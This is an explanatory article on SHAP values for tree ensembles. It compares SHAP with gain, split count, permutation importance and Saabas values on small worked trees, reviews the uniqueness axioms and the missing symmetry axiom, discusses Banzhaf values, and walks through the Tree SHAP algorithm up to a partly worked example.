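# Consistent feature attribution for tree models: SHAP values and their tests on known decision trees

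## How were tree predictions credited to features before SHAP, and what went wrong?

Feature attribution explains a machine-learning model's output by giving each input feature, such as a patient's age or the presence of a cough, a number that represents its share of the credit. A lender can use an attribution to tell an applicant which entries on a form lowered a credit score, and a hospital can use one to check that a risk model relies on sensible measurements. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanation) values are one of the best-known kinds of attribution. They apply the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing the proceeds of joint work among the people who took part.

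Between 2017 and 2020, Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, then both at the University of Washington, and a growing group of colleagues argued for using SHAP values in models built from decision trees. Half of their case was criticism of the methods already in use. They argued that a feature's standard score can fall when the feature comes to matter more.

### Trees and ensembles

A decision tree is a flowchart for prediction. Each internal node compares one feature with a threshold and sends the case left or right. Each leaf holds a number, which is the prediction for every case that lands there. A case's decision path is its route from the top node, the root, down to its leaf. Training algorithms usually grow trees greedily from the root down, choosing at each node the split that most reduces the error on the training examples there and never revising earlier splits.

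A node's cover is the number of training examples that reach it. Cover matters for attribution because the expected output at a node is the mean of the leaf values below it, weighted by each leaf's cover.

A small tree hardly needs explaining because anyone can read it, but most tree models in use are ensembles, which average or add the outputs of many trees. A random forest averages trees that differ because each is grown with some randomness. Gradient boosting adds trees one at a time, fitting each to the errors that remain after the earlier trees. In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) modeled mortality risk with 6,765 boosted trees, each at most four splits deep. A single prediction from that model follows one path through every tree, and a list of all those paths would be too long to help anyone understand the prediction.

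A local attribution explains one prediction of such a model, such as the risk score of one patient. A global attribution summarises a feature's importance over a whole dataset. The two can differ. In the mortality model, blood protein has little global importance, but for a few people a high reading has a very large effect on the predicted risk.

### The older scores

The oldest of the common global scores is gain, which goes back to work by Leo Breiman and colleagues in 1984. It credits a feature with the reduction in training error from all the splits on that feature. For a split at node j with children a and b, when squared error is the measure,

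gain of the split = (r_j · E_j − r_a · E_a − r_b · E_b) / N

where r is a node's cover, E is the mean squared error at the node if one predicts the average label there, and N is the size of the training set. Adding this up over every split on a feature, in every tree, produces the feature's gain. XGBoost, scikit-learn and the R package gbm, three popular software packages for tree ensembles, all reported gain by default in 2017, and many procedures for choosing which features to keep in a model rely on it.

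*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) discusses two other global scores. Split count is the number of times the trees split on a feature, so a split that removes half the error counts the same as one that removes almost none. Permutation importance is the increase in the model's error when one feature's values are shuffled among the test cases.

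For single predictions there was much less to choose from. Methods that treat the model as a black box and run it over and over will work on trees, but they are slow and their answers vary from run to run. The one method made for trees that assigned a number to each feature came from a 2014 blog post by Ando Saabas. To explain a case, one walks down its decision path. At each split one takes the expected output at the child the case enters, subtracts the expected output at the node it is leaving, and credits the difference to the feature the node splits on:

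Saabas value of feature i = sum of (expected output at child − expected output at node), over the nodes on the path that split on i

For an ensemble, the method adds up the results from all the trees, or averages them if the ensemble averages its trees' predictions. The differences telescope, so the Saabas values always sum to the prediction minus the overall mean, a useful property called local accuracy. The method is also very fast, because it needs only one pass down each tree. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles*, noted that the latest version of XGBoost at the time had it built in.

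Gain credits a feature with the change in error at a split, while the Saabas method credits it with the change in expected output. Lundberg and Lee called both "path" methods because they take features in the order the tree tests them, and this dependence on order causes their problems.

### How the charge developed

The short 2017 workshop paper based its criticism on two tiny trees. In the same year, Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP values for models of any kind. The 2018 preprint, which they wrote with Gabriel Erion, kept the two trees, added permutation importance to the comparison, and reported a survey of how people divide credit on one of the trees. *Explainable AI for Trees*, the 2019 preprint, used three medical datasets and examined the Saabas method further, with a test on larger trees and a theorem about when the method works. A revised version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*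 in 2020 as *From Local Explanations to Global Understanding with Explainable AI for Trees*. In it, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues wrote that a feature's Saabas value may fall as the model's dependence on the feature grows, "the opposite of what an effective attribution method should do".

### Fever and cough

The two trees predict an invented risk score from two yes-or-no features, Fever and Cough. Model A outputs 80 for a patient with both symptoms and 0 for everybody else. It splits on Fever at the root and on Cough at both children. Model B adds 10 to this score whenever the patient has a cough, so its leaves hold 0, 0, 10 and 90. It splits on Cough at the root and on Fever at both children.

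Lundberg and colleagues assume that each leaf holds a quarter of the training examples and that every example's label equals its leaf's prediction. The mean output is then 20 for Model A and 25 for Model B.

Cough clearly matters more in Model B than in Model A. If a patient has a fever, adding a cough raises the output by 80 in Model A and by 90 in Model B. Without a fever, a cough adds 0 in Model A and 10 in Model B. In both models, fever adds 80 if the patient has a cough and nothing otherwise.

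For a patient with both symptoms, the expected output in Model A starts at 20, rises to 40 after the split on Fever (half of the patients with a fever score 0 and half score 80), and reaches 80 at the leaf. The Saabas values are therefore 40 − 20 = 20 for Fever and 80 − 40 = 40 for Cough. In Model B, the expected output starts at 25, rises to 50 after the split on Cough, and reaches 90 at the leaf, so Cough gets 25 and Fever gets 40. Cough gets less credit in Model B than in Model A, although its effect on the output is larger for every patient.

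Gain has the same problem. Before any splits, the mean squared error of Model A's data is 1,200. The split on Fever reduces it to 800, and the splits on Cough reduce it to 0, so Fever has a gain of 400 and Cough a gain of 800. Model B's data start with an error of 1,425. The split on Cough removes 625 of that and the splits on Fever remove the other 800, so Cough's gain falls from 800 in Model A to 625 in Model B.

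Split count needs no arithmetic. Model A splits on Cough twice and Model B splits on it once.

Permutation importance is the exception, because it correctly scores Cough higher in Model B than in Model A. On a large dataset with the same even spread, shuffling Cough changes its value for about half the patients. In Model A, the squared error for these patients is 80² if they have a fever and 0 if they don't, so the mean squared error across all patients is 1,600. In Model B, the squared errors are 90² and 10², so the mean is 2,050.

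| Score | Cough, Model A | Cough, Model B | Fever, Model A | Fever, Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saabas value (patient with both symptoms) | 40 | 25 | 20 | 40 |
| Gain (mean squared error) | 800 | 625 | 400 | 800 |
| Split count | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Permutation (rise in mean squared error) | 1,600 | 2,050 | 1,600 | 1,600 |

Lundberg and colleagues call a method inconsistent if a feature's score can fall when the model is changed to rely on that feature more. In the 2018 preprint, gain, split count and the Saabas method fail this test, while permutation importance passes. But permutation importance scores features only for the model as a whole, not for individual predictions, and its scores are not shares of a total. For Model A, the two scores add to 3,200, while the total variance of the output is 1,200. According to the 2019 preprint, permutation importance can also miss interactions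 among several features.

The leaf values in the figure are rounded, according to a footnote in the 2018 preprint. Both leaves on the no-fever side of Model A are shown as 0, as are both leaves on the no-cough side of Model B, so the splits above them appear to do nothing. The actual values differed slightly, which is why the training software did not prune those splits.

The idle splits don't affect the results for gain or the Saabas values, because they have essentially no gain and are not on the path of a patient with both symptoms. They do affect split count. If both trees are pruned, each feature has one split in each model, so the count for Cough stays at 1 instead of falling from 2 to 1. The split-count reversal depends entirely on two splits that do next to nothing, which is perhaps a better argument against counting splits than the reversal itself.

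### Why the credit fell

We can write the Saabas method in the notation that Lundberg and colleagues use for SHAP values. The value function f_x(S) is the expected output for patient x when we know only the features in the set S. At a node j, the Saabas method credits the feature there with f_x(A_j ∪ {j}) − f_x(A_j), where A_j is the set of features that the path has already tested. This is the change in expected output when the feature is added to those above it in the tree.

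For a patient with both symptoms, Cough's contribution depends on whether it comes first, when nothing else is known, or second, when the fever is already known. In Model A, it adds 20 if it comes first and 40 if it comes second. In Model B, it adds 25 if it comes first (from 25 to 50) and 45 if it comes second (from 45 to 90), so both contributions are 5 higher. But Model A tests Cough second and Model B tests it first, so the Saabas method credits Cough with 40 in Model A and 25 in Model B. The SHAP value is the average over both orders, which rises from 30 to 35.

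Cough moves to the top of the tree in Model B because it has become more important. A greedy algorithm choosing the root picks Cough, which reduces error by 625, over Fever, which reduces it by 400. Yet Cough receives less credit in this position.

In Model A, however, the two candidates for the root tie at 400, though the unrounded leaf values may have broken the tie. If the tree had split on Cough first, it would compute the same function, but Cough's Saabas value would be 20 instead of 40. The value would then have risen to 25 in Model B, and there would have been no reversal. If anything, this makes the problem worse, because the same function on the same dataset can have two different attributions, depending on an arbitrary tie-break during training.

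The Saabas method accurately describes how the running average changed as this patient went down this tree, which may be the right thing to look at when debugging a particular tree. Gain likewise accurately records where the error fell during training. Calling these methods inconsistent assumes that an attribution should depend on what the model computes and not on how the tree lays out the computation. Most users of these scores do assume this, because they want to know which feature matters more. Model B alone shows that the scores can mislead them. It treats the two symptoms alike except for adding 10 points for a cough, yet the Saabas method gives Fever 40 and Cough 25.

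Lundberg and colleagues conclude that attribution values cannot be reliably compared without consistency. This is correct as a statement about guarantees. The two trees prove that a reversal can happen, but experiments are needed to measure how often it happens in an ensemble of several thousand trees.

### Longer chains of AND

In the 2019 preprint, Lundberg and colleagues examined how the problem grows with depth, using trees that compute an AND of many features, so that the output is high only if every feature is present. If the features are independent and equally common, they play identical roles and deserve equal credit, but the Saabas method gives much less credit to splits near the root than to those near the leaves.

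Suppose a tree has ten features, each present in half of all cases, and its output is 1,024 when all ten are present and 0 otherwise. The expected output is 1 at the root and doubles with each feature found to be present, until it reaches 1,024. The Saabas method credits the feature at the root with 1 and the feature at the bottom with 512, while an equal division would give each feature 102.3. Gain, measured as the reduction in mean squared error, gives the features the same scores as Saabas, so the global score is just as skewed as the local one. Model A is the two-feature case, with Saabas values of 20 and 40 and gains of 400 and 800.

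Lundberg and colleagues find this especially troubling because greedy training puts the most useful features near the root. Their concern applies to real trees, as in Model B, where Cough moves to the root. It does not quite apply to a pure AND of identical features, because no feature is more useful than another and their order is arbitrary.

The Saabas method can also give the root too much credit. Suppose the output is high if at least one of two features is present. For a case with both, the path ends after the tree tests the root feature, which settles the answer. The root feature gets all the credit and the other gets none, though the two are interchangeable. When independent features add up with no interaction, their order makes no difference. The extra 10 points in Model B contribute 5 to Cough's credit whether Cough comes first or second. The distortion therefore comes from interactions,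 which are a large part of the reason for using trees, and its direction depends on the kind of interaction.

### When the order stops mattering

If the fault lies in using a single order, a model whose trees use many different orders should be less affected. The 2019 preprint proves that Saabas values equal SHAP values in the limit of infinitely many totally random, fully developed trees on binary features.

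In a totally random tree, the algorithm picks the feature for each split by chance, without using the labels. A fully developed tree keeps splitting until every path has used every feature. If the features are binary, one split separates all of a feature's values, so no feature needs to appear twice on a path. Each decision path is then a random ordering of all the features, and the Saabas values from that tree are what each feature adds in that one ordering. With infinitely many trees, every ordering occurs equally often. Averaging the Saabas values over the trees therefore averages them over all orderings, which is how the Shapley value is defined.

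Two features can be ordered in only two ways. In a forest that computes Model A's function, half the trees test Fever first and credit Cough with 40, and the other half test Cough first and credit it with 20. Cough's average credit is 30, the same as its SHAP value.

Earlier work had similarly justified gain by showing that, in the same limit, it recovers the mutual information between the features and the label, which measures how much one learns about the label from knowing the features. Lundberg and colleagues drew on that result. With finitely many greedy trees, however, gain becomes biased, and researchers have devised corrections for use in feature selection.

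*From global to local MDI variable importances for random forests* (2021) defines a local version of gain (also called mean decrease of impurity, or MDI). It adds up the reductions in impurity along a case's decision path, just as Saabas adds up changes in output. This score is simpler than SHAP values and takes much less computation. It too lacks some properties of Shapley values in general but regains them for totally randomised trees, at least asymptotically.

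The theorem may not reassure practitioners much, because real ensembles are finite and grown by greedy algorithms. Their trees are also often shallow. The mortality model has 79 features, but a path with four splits can test at most four of them. Adding trees won't necessarily help, because if the same strong feature is at the root of every tree, every tree has the same bias, and so does their average.

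Lundberg and colleagues report that, in tests on chronic kidney disease data, Saabas values come closer to Shapley values as the number of trees increases. However, they compared a single decision tree, a random forest and a gradient boosted model, which differ in more than the number of trees. The result fits the theorem, but it does not establish how many trees are enough, or whether Saabas values for greedily grown trees ever reach the Shapley values. Lundberg and colleagues avoid relying on the forest to supply the feature orderings by computing the average over all orderings for each tree, whatever its shape.

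## Which axioms lead to SHAP values, and does the uniqueness proof hold?

Averaging over all orderings makes an attribution independent of the tree's layout, but so would a simpler rule, such as revealing the features in alphabetical order for every tree and every patient. Lundberg and Lee prefer the average because of a theorem from game theory that only one way of dividing credit satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions, or axioms. The theorem is correct, but the list that Lundberg and Lee published in 2017, and that the later papers on trees repeated, omits an axiom the theorem needs, and the alphabetical rule satisfies every axiom they listed.

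### The Shapley formula

Let N be the set of all M features. For a patient x, f_x(∅) is the mean output, which we expect before knowing anything about the patient, and f_x(N) is the model's prediction. For other subsets of N, the expected output can be defined in more than one way. Every axiom below depends on that choice, which is why Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, call the uniqueness result meaningless.

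A feature's marginal contribution to a set S is f_x(S ∪ {i}) − f_x(S), the change in the value function when feature i joins S. The Shapley value averages a feature's marginal contributions over all M! orders in which one can reveal the features:

φ_i = (1/M!) · Σ_R [f_x(P ∪ {i}) − f_x(P)]

Here R runs over the orderings, and P is the set of features that come before i in R. Many orderings share the same P. The members of a set S can precede i in |S|! different orders, and the remaining features can follow it in (M − |S| − 1)! orders, so we can collect these terms and sum over the sets S that do not contain i:

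φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] · [f_x(S ∪ {i}) − f_x(S)]

With three features, the weights are 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for each of the two single features, and 1/3 for the pair. The weights for each set size therefore add up to 1/3.

For the patient with a fever and a cough, the two small trees have these value functions:

| Known features | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 25 |
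| Fever | 40 | 45 |
| Cough | 40 | 50 |
| Both | 80 | 90 |

As before, Cough's SHAP value is 30 in Model A and 35 in Model B. In both models, Fever adds 20 if it comes first and 40 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is the average, 30. Of the extra 10 points Model B gives for a cough, 5 go to Cough's SHAP value and the other 5 raise the mean output from 20 to 25.

### The axioms, in two versions

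Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, consider all methods that explain a prediction as a base value φ_0 plus one number for each feature. They attach to each case a row of zeros and ones, x', in which x'_i is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is absent, as when a patient never had a certain blood test. They then state three axioms:

- Local accuracy: f(x) = φ_0 + Σ_i φ_i x'_i, where φ_0 = f_x(∅).
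- Missingness: if x'_i = 0, then φ_i = 0.
- Consistency: take any two models f and f'. If f'_x(S ∪ {i}) − f'_x(S) ≥ f_x(S ∪ {i}) − f_x(S) for every set S, then φ_i(f', x) ≥ φ_i(f, x).

In the 2019 preprint, Lundberg and colleagues kept the name "missingness" but changed the axiom:

- Missingness (2019): if f_x(S ∪ {i}) = f_x(S) for every set S, then φ_i = 0.

The 2017 version applies only to features missing from the case, so it doesn't constrain the scores when every feature is present. The 2019 version applies to any feature that never changes the value function. For example, we can alter a rule that satisfies the axioms by adding 5 to every Fever score and subtracting 5 from every Cough score whenever both features are present. The scores' total and the comparisons between models don't change, so the altered rule still satisfies all the 2017 axioms. It fails the 2019 version because it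 would give Fever 5 points even for a model that ignores fever.

Consistency implies that a feature's attribution can depend only on its own marginal contributions, and most of the uniqueness proof comes from this. If those contributions are the same in two models, the consistency inequality holds in both directions, so the feature must get the same attribution in both.

### From Shapley to Young

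Lloyd Shapley derived his value in 1953 for games in which any group of players can earn some amount together. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) lists his axioms in modern form: efficiency, linearity, null player and symmetry. Efficiency means that the shares add up to what all the players earn together. Linearity means that if two games are combined in a weighted sum, each player's share is the same weighted sum of that player's shares in the two games. Under the null player axiom, a player who never adds anything gets nothing, and under symmetry, two players who make the same marginal contributions get the same share. When the players are features, efficiency becomes local accuracy, and the null player axiom becomes missingness as Lundberg and colleagues stated it in 2019.

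In *Monotonic solutions of cooperative games* (1985), Peyton Young replaced linearity and the null player axiom with strong monotonicity, which is the same condition as consistency. Young proved that the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies efficiency, symmetry and strong monotonicity. These axioms are easier to defend, because it is easier to justify that credit should not fall when contributions rise than that credit should be linear. *Coalitional Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value* (2023) notes that Young needed strong monotonicity only for the case where a player's contributions are equal in two games.

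Two features are enough to show how the argument finds SHAP values without the Shapley formula. If we also add 10 points for a fever to Model B, a patient with neither symptom scores 0, a patient with one scores 10, and a patient with both scores 100. The symptoms now play identical roles. The mean output is 30, which leaves 70 points to divide for the patient with both, and symmetry and local accuracy force a split of 35 and 35. Adding the fever bonus doesn't change Cough's contribution, which is still 25 if it comes first and 45 if it comes second. By consistency, Cough must therefore get 35 in Model B too, and local accuracy leaves 65 − 35 = 30 for Fever.

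For the general case, Young writes a game as a sum of simple pieces. In each piece, a certain group earns a fixed amount if all its members take part, and nothing otherwise. Model B has three pieces: 20 for Fever, 25 for Cough, and 20 for the pair. If a player is outside a piece's group, deleting that piece does not change the player's marginal contributions, so the smaller game determines the player's share. The players who belong to every group are interchangeable, so they divide what remains equally. Repeating this step reduces any game to one in which nobody earns anything.

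Pintér (2008), in *Young's axiomatization of the Shapley value*, proves the theorem differently, using chains of games, with steps like the one from Model B to its even-handed relative. In Pintér's example, three players earn nothing alone. Players 1 and 2 earn 3 together, players 1 and 3 earn 1, players 2 and 3 earn 2, and all three earn 3. To find player 2's share, Pintér raises the earnings of players 1 and 3 to 2 and those of all three to 4. This makes players 1 and 2 interchangeable without changing player 2's contributions. Pintér then changes the earnings to 2 for every pair and 3 for all three, which makes everyone interchangeable without changing player 3's contributions. Each player gets 1 in this third game, so player 3 also gets 1 in the second. Players 1 and 2 share the other 3 equally there, so player 2 gets 1.5 in both the second game and the original.

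Such chains work only if the axioms cover every intermediate game. Pintér points out that an axiom system can uniquely determine the Shapley value on one class of games but not on a narrower class. Trees on independent yes-or-no features meet the requirement, because we can choose a tree's leaves to produce any value function.

### The missing axiom

Lundberg and Lee (2016), in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, still listed all three of Young's axioms. The next year they dropped symmetry, saying they had shown it to be redundant in this setting. For features, symmetry requires that φ_i = φ_j whenever f_x(S ∪ {i}) = f_x(S ∪ {j}) for every set S that contains neither i nor j.

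It is not redundant. Suppose we always reveal Fever before Cough, whatever the tree looks like:

| Rule (patient with both symptoms) | Fever, Model A | Cough, Model A | Fever, Model B | Cough, Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP value | 30 | 30 | 30 | 35 |
| Fever always first | 20 | 40 | 20 | 45 |
| Saabas value | 20 | 40 | 40 | 25 |

The Fever-first rule is locally accurate, since the steps from the mean to the prediction add up. It satisfies both versions of missingness, because an absent feature gets nothing and a feature that never changes the value function adds zero wherever it comes in the order. It is also consistent, because a feature's score is always the same one of its marginal contributions, so the score cannot fall if all of them rise or stay the same. Cough's score, for example, rises from 40 to 45. But in Model A the rule gives one symptom twice as much credit as the other,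 even though their marginal contributions are identical.

van Batenburg (2025), in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, a bachelor's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, proves this for any number of features. The rule in the thesis starts with all the features present and removes them in a fixed order, crediting each with the drop it causes. For two features that are worth 1 each alone and 3 together, it assigns credits of 2 and 1. The thesis also finds the slip in the 2017 supplement. At one line of the proof, Lundberg and Lee swap two features and assume that their attributions swap as well, which is the very symmetry that they set out to derive.

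Aaron Fisher traces the error to the same line in an undated comment, *The uniqueness of SHAP depends on how you handle external information*, written after discussions with the SHAP authors. Fisher gives a broader counterexample, in which any weighted average over the orderings satisfies the 2017 axioms as long as the weights are not negative and add up to 1. Fisher leaves open whether every solution has this form. Under the 2017 wording, not every solution does, because the rule that moves 5 points from Cough to Fever is not an average over orderings.

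Restoring symmetry can conflict with the 2017 version of missingness. If one of two interchangeable features is absent, missingness gives it zero credit, symmetry then gives the other zero as well, and the credits no longer add up. The credits from the formula printed in 2017 also fail to add up when some inputs are absent. In the thesis, van Batenburg fixes both problems by applying symmetry, consistency and the formula only to the features that are present. Van Batenburg then converts each model into a game and each game back into a model, checks that the axioms correspond, and concludes from Young's theorem that only the Shapley value satisfies them.

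The repair leaves every SHAP value unchanged, but anyone justifying SHAP values must now justify symmetry too. Fisher doubts that symmetry is always desirable. In one of the comment's invented examples, an analyst estimates the chance that a health-care worker has COVID-19. The estimate is 10% before any evidence and 98% once the analyst knows that the worker has a fever, a positive swab and no cough. Learning of the fever adds 10 percentage points if it comes first, but only 3 if it comes straight after the swab. The fever's attribution is about 7.2 points when averaged over all six orders, but 10 when averaged over only those in which the swab comes last, as it usually does in practice.

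Fisher adds that symmetry is easier to defend in Shapley's original setting, where one can subtract the cost of recruiting a player from the group's earnings, so that the order of recruitment hardly matters. In diagnosis, the cost of a swab is in dollars and the prediction is a probability, so one cannot be subtracted from the other. Fisher's argument seems right for explaining a diagnosis made in stages. But a tree ensemble usually receives all its features at once, so there is no order of measurement to consider when explaining how it uses them. Symmetry is then hard to reject, because any departure from it would favour one feature over another for reasons outside the model.

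### What is wrong with Saabas values

The counterexample also undermines an argument about the Saabas method. In 2019 Lundberg and colleagues reasoned that Saabas values do not average over all orderings, therefore do not match the SHAP values, "and so must violate consistency". Saabas values do violate consistency, as Cough's fall from 40 to 25 shows, but this does not follow from their failure to average over all orderings, because the Fever-first rule does not do so either and is consistent.

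Saabas values are inconsistent because the order of the features changes with the tree. Cough comes second in Model A and first in Model B. If we use the same order for both models, Cough's credit rises by 5, from 40 to 45 if Fever comes first and from 20 to 25 if Cough does.

Lundberg and colleagues trace two problems to the same cause, but a fixed order solves only the first, the reversal between Models A and B, which violates consistency. The second is the uneven credit in a long AND, which violates symmetry. In the tree with ten interchangeable features, a fixed order would still give one feature 1 point and another 512.

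### Can we compare two features?

Lundberg and colleagues say that nobody can reliably compare attributions without consistency, and in 2019 they added that consistency makes such comparisons meaningful. But the axiom compares one feature across two models, not two features in the same model. The Fever-first rule, for example, is consistent, yet it ranks Cough far above Fever in Model A, where the two features have equal roles.

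To see when one feature must outrank another, we can subtract one Shapley value from the other. Most terms cancel or combine, leaving

φ_i − φ_j = Σ_S w(S) · [f_x(S ∪ {i}) − f_x(S ∪ {j})], with w(S) = |S|! (M − |S| − 2)! / (M − 1)!

where S runs over the sets that contain neither feature. The weights are positive and add up to 1, so the lead of i over j is a weighted average of head-to-head comparisons. In each comparison, we add either i or j to the same set and see which gives the higher value. If i does at least as well as j every time, then φ_i is at least φ_j.

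Suppose feature i's marginal contribution is at least as large as feature j's in every comparison. Consistency implies that i gets at least as much credit as j, but only if we also assume that credit doesn't depend on the features' names. Consider a second model in which i and j have swapped roles. The marginal contributions of i are at least as large in the original model as in the second, so by consistency its credit is too. Since names don't matter, i's credit in the second model equals j's credit in the original, so i gets at least as much credit as j in the original.

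With two features, there is only one comparison to make. In Model B, it is 50 for Cough against 45 for Fever, and this difference of 5 equals the difference between their SHAP values. The trees that Lundberg and colleagues use to show why consistency matters are therefore too small for the ranking of their features to be in doubt.

In larger models, two rules that are both symmetric and consistent can disagree about which of two features matters more. Suppose there are four features, and i adds 4 points more than j when neither of the other two is known, 3 points less when exactly one is known, and the same amount when both are known. The Shapley weights are 1/3 for the first case, 1/6 for each of the two cases where one feature is known, and 1/3 for the last, so i leads by 4/3 − 1 = 1/3 of a point. With equal weights of 1/4, i would trail by half a point. Local accuracy decides in favour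 of the Shapley weights, but it is a requirement about what the attributions sum to, and it is not obvious why that should settle which feature matters more.

Consistency also applies to signed attributions rather than their magnitudes. If all of a feature's marginal contributions go from −10 to −5, its attribution must rise, even though its influence on the prediction has shrunk. The axiom alone therefore doesn't justify ranking features by magnitude, as most importance charts do.

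### Giving up local accuracy

The equal weights in that example belong to the Banzhaf value, which game theorists developed to measure voting power. It gives every set of other features the same weight:

β_i = (1/2^(M−1)) · Σ_S [f_x(S ∪ {i}) − f_x(S)]

The Banzhaf value of feature i can be read as the expected change in the output when we learn feature i, if a separate coin toss decides whether we already know each of the other features. In *Improved feature importance computation for tree models based on the Banzhaf value*, Karczmarz, Michalak and colleagues (2022) argue for using it on tree ensembles. It is symmetric, linear and consistent, and it gives zero to a feature that never changes the value function, but it is not locally accurate.

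For two features, the Banzhaf and Shapley values are identical, so tests on Models A and B cannot distinguish them. With three features, the values can differ, but the difference between any two features' values is the same under both methods, so the rankings still agree. On bigger trees, Banzhaf values can violate local accuracy by a large amount. For the AND of ten features with an output of 1,024, each feature's Banzhaf value is 1.5^9, or about 38.4, so the ten together account for only 384 of the 1,023 points between the mean and the prediction. The SHAP values are 102.3 each and account for all 1,023.

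Rescaling the Banzhaf values to sum to the required total makes them locally accurate and keeps them symmetric. But they still differ from the Shapley values, so by Young's theorem they must violate consistency.

The Banzhaf value gives up local accuracy but satisfies 2-efficiency, under which merging two features into one gives the merged feature the sum of their credits. Suppose three features together add 12 points, but only when we know all three. Their Shapley values are 4 each. If we merge two of them, say the two numbers in a blood pressure reading, the merged feature gets 6 rather than 8. The Banzhaf values are 3 each, and the merged feature gets 6, the sum of the two old values. However, the three Banzhaf values before the merger add up to 9 rather than 12, which violates local accuracy.

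In *Improved Feature Importance Computations for Tree Models*, an earlier version of the work, Karczmarz, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021) tested on four datasets whether Shapley and Banzhaf values rank features alike. On three of them, the 20 most important features by average size were in the same order. For single predictions, on three of the datasets, one swap was enough on average to turn the Shapley order of the top ten features into the Banzhaf order. Doubtful rankings like the one in the four-feature example therefore seem fairly rare, or at least seem to involve features that are close together.

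A theorem in the same preprint explains part of the agreement. If all features are yes-or-no, every combination is equally common, and each feature always pushes the output in the same direction, then the average size of a feature's attribution over the dataset is the same for any weights that add up to 1. Both small trees meet these conditions. Averaged over the four kinds of patient, the size of the SHAP values is 20 for each symptom in Model A, and 25 for Cough and 20 for Fever in Model B. The Fever-first rule produces the same four averages. The Saabas values happen to produce them too, so their reversal between the two models disappears when we average over patients. The order no longer matters because, among patients with a fever, learning of it adds 20 points on average whether or not we already know about the cough.

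Karczmarz and colleagues also found the Banzhaf value faster to compute and less prone to rounding errors. In one of their models, with trees only four splits deep, rounding in standard 64-bit arithmetic changed the order of the ten features with the highest Shapley values. On artificial unbalanced trees about 50 splits deep, the errors were larger than the Shapley values themselves, while the errors in the Banzhaf values were negligible.

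Karczmarz and colleagues conclude that practitioners should prefer the Banzhaf value for trees because it gives comparable explanations, is faster to compute and is much less affected by rounding errors. They remark that researchers treat local accuracy, the requirement that the values add up, as essential for sharing costs but not for measuring voting power. Their case is persuasive for ranking features, but less so when someone uses the numbers themselves. They quote an earlier defence of local accuracy, which uses the example of a model that sets insurance premiums from credit records. A customer who asks why a premium is $300 above the average would expect the amounts listed for each reason to add up to $300, and Banzhaf values generally would not.

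## How does Tree SHAP compute the values quickly?

Computing credits that add up to the prediction is slow because the Shapley formula requires the value function for every subset of the features, and each extra feature doubles the number of subsets. For models in general the problem is NP-hard, so nobody expects to find a fast exact method. Lundberg and colleagues showed in 2018 that trees are an exception, and named their algorithm Tree SHAP.

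### The slow method

The calculation of f_x(S) for one tree starts at the root. If a node tests a feature in S, the calculation moves to the child that patient x would enter. If the node tests a feature outside S, the calculation follows both branches and averages their results, weighting each by its cover. A leaf returns its value.

For the patient with both symptoms, suppose we know only about the fever. Model B first tests Cough, which is unknown, so we go down both branches. Each branch then tests Fever, which is known, so we end at the leaves with values 0 and 90. The branches have equal cover, so f_x({Fever}) is 45.

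A walk like this can visit every leaf, and the slow method repeats it for every subset of features. For T trees with at most L leaves each and M features, the total time is proportional to TL2^M. Twenty features have about a million subsets and a hundred have about 10^30, so the slow method is useful only for small models and for testing faster methods.

### What one leaf contributes

Tree SHAP gets the same numbers from a single pass down each tree, and the reason is easiest to see at a single leaf. Suppose the path to a leaf with value v tests d different features, once each. For each feature, let z be the share of the node's training examples that take the path's branch, and let o be 1 if the patient takes that branch and 0 otherwise. When the slow method runs with a set S, the leaf's value enters the average with a weight equal to the product of o for the known features and z for the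 unknown ones. Adding feature i to S replaces z_i with o_i in that product. The leaf's share of feature i's Shapley value is therefore

credit to i = v · (o_i − z_i) · Σ_S [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] · (product of o_j for j in S) · (product of z_j for the rest)

where S runs over sets of the other features on the path, and "the rest" are the path's features that are neither in S nor i itself. Features that the path never tests drop out, because deleting them from a random ordering leaves the remaining features in random order.

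This sum still has 2^(d−1) terms. But the Shapley weight of a set depends only on its size, so we need only the total of the terms for each size, which is d numbers instead of 2^(d−1). A single total wouldn't be enough, because it would mix sets that need different weights.

### EXTEND and UNWIND

As it moves down a path, Tree SHAP keeps a list with one row for each feature tested so far. Each row holds the feature's index, its z, its o and a number w. The first row's w is the weighted total for sets of size 0, the second row's w is the total for sets of size 1, and so on, so w is unrelated to the feature in its row. The list starts with a placeholder row that stands for no feature and has w = 1.

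EXTEND adds a feature to the list. Every set counted so far gives rise to two sets, one with the new feature and one without it. If the list has n rows, the entry for size k therefore splits in two:

- o · (k + 1)/(n + 1) times the entry moves up to size k + 1.
- z · (n − k)/(n + 1) times the entry stays at size k.

The fractions update the Shapley weights for the longer path.

UNWIND removes a feature from any position in the list. If o is 1, the entry for the largest size came entirely from the size below, so UNWIND recovers that earlier entry by division. It then subtracts the part of the earlier entry that stayed at its original size, and repeats these steps for each smaller size. If o is 0, nothing moved up, so UNWIND only divides each entry by its factor.

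Tree SHAP needs UNWIND in two places, one of which is at the leaves. The weights in the list are those for one further feature about to join the path, so we have to remove feature i before crediting it. The sum of the remaining w's is then the sum over S in the formula above, and feature i gets v · (o_i − z_i) times that sum.

Tree SHAP also unwinds a row when a path tests the same feature twice, say age at 60 and then age at 40. The patient's age is either known or unknown for the whole path, so it must have only one row. After unwinding the old row, Tree SHAP adds one that combines both splits. The new z is the product of the two shares, and the new o is 1 only if the patient passes both tests. If half of the examples pass the first test and a quarter of those pass the second, z is 1/8.

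### Model B by hand

For the patient with both symptoms, the list starts as w = (1). When the algorithm goes down the cough branch, EXTEND adds Cough with z = 1/2 and o = 1. Half of the entry moves up to size 1 and a quarter stays at size 0, so w becomes (1/4, 1/2).

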